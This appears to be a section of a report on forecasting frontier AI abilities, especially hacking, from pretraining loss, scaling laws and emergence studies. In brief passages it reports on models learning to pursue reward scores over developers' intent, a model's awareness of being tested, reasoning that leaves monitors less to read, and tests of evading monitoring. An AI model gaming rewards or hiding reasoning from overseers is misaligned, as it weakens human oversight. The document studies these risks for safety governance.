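Whenever the training recipe changes, a developer can correct the prediction by training a new series of small models of increasing size. The prediction can still be wrong if the change affects large models differently. An outsider who knows only the compute also needs an estimate of the developer's efficiency, which is among the most closely guarded information in the industry.

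### The break in OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI released some of this information on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest model on sale, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times faster after that.

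The size of the break depends on how one draws the trend. METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a fourfold break would have made a forecast based on the old trend badly wrong. Extending the old trend from February to November gives a fall of about 0.017, while the steeper trend gives a fall of about 0.117. The difference of 0.10 is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

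Raschka points out that OpenAI plotted loss against time and left out training compute, so the rapid fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean that the company's scaling laws failed. Loss could have fallen quickly because OpenAI suddenly trained much larger models, found a better training recipe, or did both. Its researchers may have predicted the improvement from their small models.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers the most mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its technical problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity that had been growing in the meantime. This fits the timing of a model codenamed Spud, which appeared around March 2026 and which OpenAI president Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition together.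 Although gw is not certain of this explanation, gw thinks others should have to improve on it.

The measurements could also exaggerate the break. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. The new tokenizer generally produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse beside GPT-4 than it should. That could flatten the early part of the curve and make the later fall look more abrupt, but it could not produce a steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

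A third possibility is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do a growing share of it. thezvi takes the record as further evidence that progress is accelerating. Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published on 4 December, can partly test whether the break reflects an industry-wide speed-up or a backlog at OpenAI, because only an industry-wide speed-up should appear in it. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but a less distinct one. METR thinks part of the difference may come from OpenAI's unusually flat record before 2026. The figures appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025,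 or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The later rate is more than twice the earlier one, which suggests that some of the speed-up extends beyond OpenAI. But OpenAI's rate rose about sevenfold, even though METR left its unreleased model out of the fit, so a backlog at OpenAI probably explains much of the break.

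The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI has been catching up, its progress should slow once it has used up the backlog, but if research has permanently sped up, the steep trend could continue. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at a fall of 0.156 a year, or in nearly a year and a half at 0.022 a year.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

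Among models trained in similar ways, lower loss generally goes with greater ability, and loss predicts behaviour better than size or compute does. Raschka says loss still closely matches how well a model seems to perform in real use. But developers no longer train their models in similar ways, because they have put far more effort into reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal capability index. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the method behind Epoch AI's public index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. The table gives Kaplan's figures as 机器之心 reports them. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

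| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
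| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but differed by 22 points on the index. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal set-up and OpenAI's with public settings, which makes comparisons between the two companies' models less reliable but does not affect comparisons among OpenAI's models.

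The Claude figures from 2026 look much more orderly. A straight line through six of that year's seven models, leaving out the November one, rises about 5.2 index points for every 0.01 fall in loss. For a model with a loss of 0.225, the line predicts an index of 184.8, and the November model scored 186.3. That 1.5-point error is small compared with the 13.6 points a year that the index gained on Anthropic's earlier trend line. But this is an easy test, with few models and a loss that Anthropic had already measured. A forecaster working before training would also have to predict the loss, and being off by 0.005 would add another 2.6 points of error to the predicted index.

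The same line greatly overestimates older models. At a loss of 0.279 it predicts an index of 157, but the three Sonnets scored between 130 and 140.5. Anthropic trained the 2026 models within a few months of each other, probably with similar post-training, while the Sonnets came from an earlier period. A forecaster who fitted a line to the models available in early 2025 would have underestimated the 2026 models. Loss can therefore rank models within one generation without accurately predicting the ability of the next.

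In a METR note of 5 December 2026, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich hypothesise that loss and capability indexes diverge because models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that reasons well through a long answer can solve harder problems, even if it is no better at predicting the next token of someone else's text. Capability indexes reward this skill because they let models write long answers, but pretraining loss does not measure it. OpenAI says that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity.

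The hypothesis fits the timing of the two trends. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break then. OpenAI may have relied mainly on better use of output tokens in the first period and on better pretraining in the second, which would have kept the index rising at a fairly steady pace. METR presents the note as unfinished, but if it is right, an index trend may be easier to extend than a loss trend, because one source of progress can make up for a slowdown in the other.

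Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". An upper bound would be more useful for a safety rule. A low predicted loss is a reason to expect a capable model, but a high one does not rule out a dangerous model, because the developer can add a great deal of ability afterwards.

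These comparisons all concern general ability. Hacking ability is harder to predict from loss because material on exploiting software is probably a tiny part of any test text. If it made up one token in a thousand, and a change to the training data lowered the loss on those tokens from 1.5 to 1.0, the model would be far better at predicting text about exploits, but this would lower its overall loss by only 0.0005. A forecaster could measure the loss on security material separately, but would still have to find out how that loss relates to success in real tests.

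### Pachocki's proposal and its critics

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal for governing AI development. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The industry would then agree on the next limit.

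Pachocki has several reasons for choosing loss. It summarises broad ability in one number, and it does not reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do when models start to get everything right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Most importantly, it may help them anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

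Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be, so he largely concedes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. But they disagree about what follows, and Pachocki sees this ignorance as a reason to stop at an agreed point and prepare. The limit could be a sensible precaution, but a company or regulator cannot tell from a predicted loss of 0.70 whether a planned model will be able to break into a corporate network.

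A common limit would also need a common unit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. The total loss is 200 for both, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second seems much better when loss is measured per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard. Developers would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data, whereas each company now tests on its own private data.

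Developers could also manipulate pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists several ways to make a model's loss look worse without harming its final performance. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each training step) near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of its training text drift from that of the test. No customer pays for a low loss, so raising it would cost almost nothing, whereas a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company determined to sabotage its own result could easily do so.

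Today's relation between loss and ability was observed in models from companies that were trying to make loss as low as possible. If a limit gave companies a reason to prefer a higher loss, forecasters could no longer rely on that relation, even if no company cheated deliberately.

Kaplan's main objection is that the limit would not cover reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies under such a limit would have good reason to apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model. They could also move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not apply.

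Kaplan also thinks this route could be less safe, because heavy optimisation against a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models post-trained together, the larger models behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. He accepts OpenAI's earlier point that stronger pretraining has its own danger, because as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

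Both companies want to keep measuring loss. Kaplan would use it as an early warning, alongside a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Loss is the only one of these measures that developers can already forecast well from small training runs. The others require a trained model, so a rule based on them could not be applied before then unless developers found a way to predict the model's test scores directly.

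## Can task scores be predicted from smaller models?

Developers can predict many ordinary benchmark scores to within a few percentage points by testing much smaller models, if they keep the training recipe fixed and the small models already do better than chance. But small models usually solve no hard hacking challenges, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

### From compute to loss to score

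The usual method predicts the large model's loss from its planned size and data, then converts that loss into a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to predict the scores of two open models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained a ladder of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mix of data. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

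Instead of loss on general text, Bhagia and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a benchmark's multiple-choice questions. They called this the task loss. To predict it, they used the same formula as Hoffmann and colleagues, with new constants for each benchmark. They then converted the task loss, L, into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

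Here b is roughly the score from guessing, and a + b is the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. A weak model is on the flat lower part of the curve, where it can only guess. As its loss approaches L₀, small improvements in loss bring large gains in score, until the curve flattens again near the top.

The same error in predicted loss causes a larger error in the predicted score where the score changes faster with loss. Suppose that guessing earns nothing on a test, a perfect score is possible, and the logit of the score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), changes linearly with loss. If a forecast is off by up to 0.5 on the logit scale, the actual score could be anywhere from 38% to 62% when the prediction is 50%. The range is 92% to 97% for a prediction of 95%, and 1.2% to 3.3% for a prediction of 2%.

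If k is 10, an error in loss of only 0.05 can have this effect. The printed and corrected Chinchilla formulas differ by slightly more than that at ten times Chinchilla's compute. A regulator who set a threshold near the middle of a test's range would therefore need forecasts where this method is least precise.

### Where predictions have worked

Bhagia and colleagues' predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger one. On four of the eight benchmarks, including the broad academic exam MMLU, they were within 2 points for both models. The predictions were much less accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss was off by 7% and the predicted score by 17%.

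A forecaster can partly anticipate such failures. Bhagia and colleagues found that the more a benchmark's loss fluctuated near the end of a small model's training, the worse the predictions for the large model tended to be (correlation 0.82).

Predicting scores directly from compute avoids combining the errors of two steps. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used this formula:

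−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a model scores 30% and α is 0.2, the left side is 1.20. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.2, or 0.63, which gives 0.76 and a predicted score of 47%.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 benchmarks, two of them in programming, the average error was 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step versions often fitted the small models better but predicted the large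 ones worse.

That comparison does not show which method is better for a frontier model. Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict scores from size and data in a single step, and their average error exceeded 30 points, but they were extrapolating much further. Their target models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run. Krajewski and colleagues' largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of Beam's pretraining compute. Both teams tested models before any reinforcement learning.

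In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict task scores. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. To predict later scores in a new run, it uses the scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve, even though the curve had the true future loss as an input. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, so they were about the right width.

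However, the network needs results from the first 20% of a run before it can predict the rest. For Beam, that would have meant five or six days of pretraining, so its forecasts come too late to help decide whether to start a run.

| Study | Models used for fitting | Models predicted | Tasks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 7 billion and 13 billion parameters | 8 multiple-choice benchmarks | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
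| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Runs with up to 6.7 times more compute | 12 benchmarks in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 90 million to 1 billion parameters | The last 80% of runs with 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 66 tasks | 1.99 points |

### Why many tasks have no clean trend

Some of this success comes from excluding certain results. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks whose results were too noisy, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

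*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On some of the others, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. Other tasks were very noisy, had no trend, or showed almost no progress until scores suddenly climbed.

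Some of the other 61% of tasks may still be predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted sudden climbs in score as failures, although an S-shaped curve might describe them well once part of the climb is visible. Before then, the scores alone do not show where the climb will begin, whether or not it is real.

Seemingly harmless changes in set-up also altered the trends. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second team that used several of the same training datasets. Three of the ten tasks that both teams tested showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. One difference between the set-ups was that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices.

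The text used to measure loss can change which training dataset appears better. When loss was measured on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models with the same loss trained on another dataset, C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on program code.

Poor tuning of small models may explain some of these irregularities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and few researchers try so many combinations.

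Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. When the team fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data but gave very different values for E, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. *Small-Scale Experiments* also relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if their size or architecture differs. This does not hold when the training data differ. Small models can therefore help a developer choose between two architectures, but they are much less useful for predicting what a large model trained on new data can do.

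### Predicting from general ability

A forecaster who cannot train a series of smaller models can use other people's models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Each family is a set of models of different sizes trained in a similar way. The paper identifies the combinations of benchmarks that best capture the differences between models. A single combination, close to an average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of those differences, and three combinations together explained about 97%.

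These combinations give a measure of general ability, S, that works across families. In simplified form, an observational scaling law consists of two equations:

logit(score) = βS + α

S = θ log C + ν

The constants β and α describe the task and apply to every family, while θ and ν describe how well one family's recipe turns compute into ability.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of stronger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024, which held up for newer models when they checked that September. In another test, they used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks. Programming ability had a large weight in these predictions, which is encouraging for forecasting hacking ability. However, they calculated GPT-4's general ability, S, from its own test results. A planned model has no test results,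 so a forecaster would have to predict S as well.

Capability indexes such as Epoch AI's use a similar idea. They assign each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and choose the values that best reproduce the known scores. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty)))

where s is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Suppose that a cyber benchmark has a difficulty of 180 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a forecast index of 180 should score 50%. If the forecast index were off by 4.1 points, the sum of the two errors in the earlier Claude example, the true score could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

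That range assumes that hacking ability depends only on general ability. None of the eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used tested hacking, so their figure of 80% does not show how closely hacking ability tracks the abilities they did test. Two models with the same index could have quite different cyber scores, and the forecaster would need to widen the range to account for that.

For a safety rule, the best score that a given amount of compute could produce may matter more than the expected score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimated this upper limit from about 7,000 sets of results. For each of six benchmarks, it fitted a curve meant to lie above 98% of scores at any given amount of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves reached 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics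 problems.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked whether newer models stayed below the curves. On four benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the curve, because better methods had raised the scores possible with the same compute. The researchers tested the curves only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so the method is untested for a training run larger than any before it. Hard hacking challenges require long chains of reasoning, so the scores possible with a given amount of compute may well keep rising, as they have in mathematics.

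### Why a new recipe needs trial runs

A recipe's hidden efficiency affects scores as well as loss. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises a score by one logit in an established model family, and the next planned run is predicted to score 30%. If that run uses a new recipe with the same effect as 50 times more compute, as Magic reports for its own, the model gains another 1.7 logits and scores 70%.

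A forecast fitted to one model family can be badly wrong for another. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) used versions of two Llama 2 models to fit a formula that predicts task scores from training compute and prompt length. For the larger Llama 2 70B, the formula was off by at most about 3 points on arithmetic, common sense and translation. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it underestimated the common-sense score by 26 points. Hu and colleagues also found that the errors of S-shaped curves were about four times larger on unfamiliar families than on repeat runs of familiar models.

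As with loss, the remedy is to train a new series of small models. Ruan and colleagues consider the three to five sizes in a typical open model family too few for reliable predictions. The small models must also be trained with any new methods planned for the large one. If the developer has changed the reinforcement learning, small models that are only pretrained will not show the effect.

### Why zeros carry almost no information

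Even a carefully built ladder of smaller models is little help in predicting scores on hard hacking challenges. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions and recorded the fastest human team's time on each, which ranged up to almost 25 hours. Without guidance, none of the eight leading models tested solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Models small enough for a ladder would do worse, and most of their scores would be zero.

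Suppose a developer gives three ladder models 50 hard challenges each, with one attempt per challenge, and they solve none. Their true success rate might be 0.01% or 0.5%. The chance of 150 failures is 98.5% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher one, so the result favours the lower rate by only about two to one. A full model that is 5 logits better would solve about 1.5% of the challenges in the first case and 43% in the second, and the test would hardly help the developer predict which.

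Repeating a test a few times does not help much in detecting low success rates. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed all eight attempts at 83 of 128 tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, so the small agent may have been able to solve some of those tasks.

A developer could instead run thousands of attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, a model would need about 30,000 attempts at similar challenges to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of attempts needed by predicting the results of many attempts from a few, but *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) found that the standard methods are statistically weak, especially when data are scarce. A small model may also lack a necessary skill altogether, in which case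 more attempts will not help.

### Ways around the zeros

Researchers have several ways to get more information from models that fail a whole task. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of them can help forecast a larger model's score on hacking tasks from small models. Existing forecasts of Cybench scores by date extend a trend among leading models instead.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues divided each Cybench challenge into subtasks, such as identifying which file contains a flaw, and gave partial credit for the answers. Models too small to solve a whole challenge could still earn points on these subtasks. But the researchers used them only to examine existing models, and did not check whether subtask scores predict which challenges a larger model will solve.

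A forecaster could also estimate the success rate at each step and multiply the rates. A model that completes each of four steps half the time would finish the task 6% of the time, and a rate of 80% at each step would raise this to 41%. Researchers at Google DeepMind used such a method in 2024 to test whether models could spread and maintain themselves without help. They started the agent at each step from a prepared state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every step of one four-step task, so dividing the task still gave only success rates of zero.

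Even when the steps produce successes, the method can give the wrong answer. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined the DeepMind approach and found that it underestimated the true success rate on many tasks. An agent may find a route that the testers did not divide into steps. For a safety forecast, underestimating the success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

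Even when a small model never solves a challenge, testers can measure the probability it gives to a written solution. Bhagia and colleagues' task loss uses this probability, which suits multiple-choice questions because each has one correct answer. A hacking challenge may have many solutions, each with a long series of commands. If a model's average loss on a 300-token solution is 0.5 per token, its chance of writing exactly that text is e^−150, or practically zero, yet it might often solve the challenge another way. The probability of one solution is therefore a very loose lower bound on the chance of success. It might still rise steadily with scale, but researchers would have to show that this rise predicts solved challenges. Krajewski and colleagues make a similar point about programming tests, where it is unclear which intermediate measure to use.

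OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, without using written solutions. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. However, it used only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. In a forecast of hacking ability, the same condition would exclude the hard challenges that matter most.

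*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace et al., 2024) found that models begin to succeed at a task earlier in their development if they are first fine-tuned on examples of it, and earlier still with more examples. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, then used the results to predict when models would begin to succeed with only the few examples in a prompt.

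They tested the method on four language and mathematics benchmarks and predicted, to within 0.1, the loss at which models would begin to succeed. In some cases they used only models with a quarter of the compute needed for success. They also applied the method to APPS, a harder programming benchmark. But an error of 0.1 would be large for a frontier model, since the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by less than that. A fourfold gap in compute is also small. If Reflection's largest ladder model used the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Beam, it had only about a fifteenth of Beam's compute.

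To apply the method to hacking, developers would need at least a few hundred worked examples that are similar in difficulty to the test challenges and kept separate from them. They would also have to secure the resulting models, which would be deliberately trained to attack systems. The method predicts when success will begin, but not how many challenges the finished model will solve.

Small models can solve simple programming problems, and Krajewski and colleagues predicted HumanEval scores with an average error of 1.7 points. A forecaster could predict a planned model's coding score this way and convert it into a hacking score. The conversion has to be based on models that already solve some hacking challenges, most naturally the developer's earlier full-size models. The conversion would fail if the new model had a different balance of skills from those models. For example, Reflection trained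 Beam on a great deal of code but tried to remove exploit collections and malware, so Beam might well be worse at hacking than its coding scores suggest.

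## Do hacking abilities appear suddenly?

A small model that scores zero on a hard hacking test may lack the ability altogether, or the ability may be growing but the test is too coarse to show it. Researchers have argued about this since 2022 as part of a debate over emergence, the apparent jump of an ability from near zero to useful as models grow. Some reported jumps came from how the tests were scored, and others have survived better scoring. The dispute matters less for cyberattacks than it might seem, because a model family that improves steadily at each step of an attack can still go from almost never completing it to completing it often.

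### The first reports

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots scores from several model families against training compute. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when accuracy rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP for a similar rise.

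Test scores that stay at chance as models grow can still rise at larger scales, as happened on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and no major change of architecture.

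Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also anticipated the main objection, that a test giving no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that models assigned more probability to the right answers well before their scores improved. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because multiple-choice tests showed jumps too, and they could not use the hidden progress to predict where a jump would come.

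### Jumps that come from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a theory. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all L digits are right. If errors are independent, the score is

score = p^L

For a five-digit answer, raising p, the chance of getting each digit right, from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the chance of getting the whole answer right from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of correct digits rises in proportion to p, from 2.5 to 4 to 4.75.

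Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted the wrong tokens in each arithmetic answer, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also re-examined the jumps that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and one giving credit only when the model's most probable choice was correct. They also created jumps in image models, for example by counting only reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff.

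In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and his colleagues advise forecasters to extrapolate a continuous measure or use a test large enough to detect very low success rates. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer as saying that the result could perhaps end the concern about unpredictable abilities. The paper is more cautious, saying that some reported jumps were mirages but explicitly leaving open that models can show real ones.

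### Jumps that survive better scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with the same data, tokenizer and basic architecture, and tested them on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with equal loss scored about equally, whatever their size.

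On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored both exams with continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct choice, and the improvement was still sudden. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU, one of those exams, and on CommonsenseQA. Lourie and colleagues review this research in *Small-Scale Experiments* and conclude that well-chosen measures reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it.

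A developer can therefore use loss to predict when a new model will pass a threshold that earlier models trained on the same data have passed, but loss is of little use for thresholds that no model has reached. For example, Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, all scored near chance on the four harder benchmarks. The figure of 2.2 also does not apply to other companies' models, because their losses are not comparable.

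### The part that chance plays

These studies mostly trained one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, separating the models that had learned a general method from those that had not.

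The most common result jumped at a certain model size, but the share of successful models grew gradually around that size. A developer who trained one model per size could see either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the random seeds. The results still formed clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error measure, so the choice of measure did not create them. No model below a certain minimum size learned the method, but that minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

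Training full-size language models many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen models, reset their final layers 80 times with different seeds, and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at least 25%, the level of guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or above. The copies scoring near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Part of the jump in MMLU scores may therefore reflect learning the test's format, which makes MMLU a doubtful guide to hacking.

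A forecaster who accepts these results has to estimate both the chance that a model acquires an ability and how well the model performs if it does. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30% and 60% at three successive ladder sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 25% chance of seeing all three fail (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4). If the full-size model then succeeds, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

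*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same randomness within training runs. The researchers examined the open Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while every model at the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint, it could largely do the task too.

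Chance should therefore matter most for abilities that a model can only just learn. A frontier developer trains its largest model once, so it cannot average results over random seeds. But hacking draws on many small skills, and chance differences in how well a model learns each one may partly cancel out, though none of these experiments tested this.

### How far ahead fine-tuning can see

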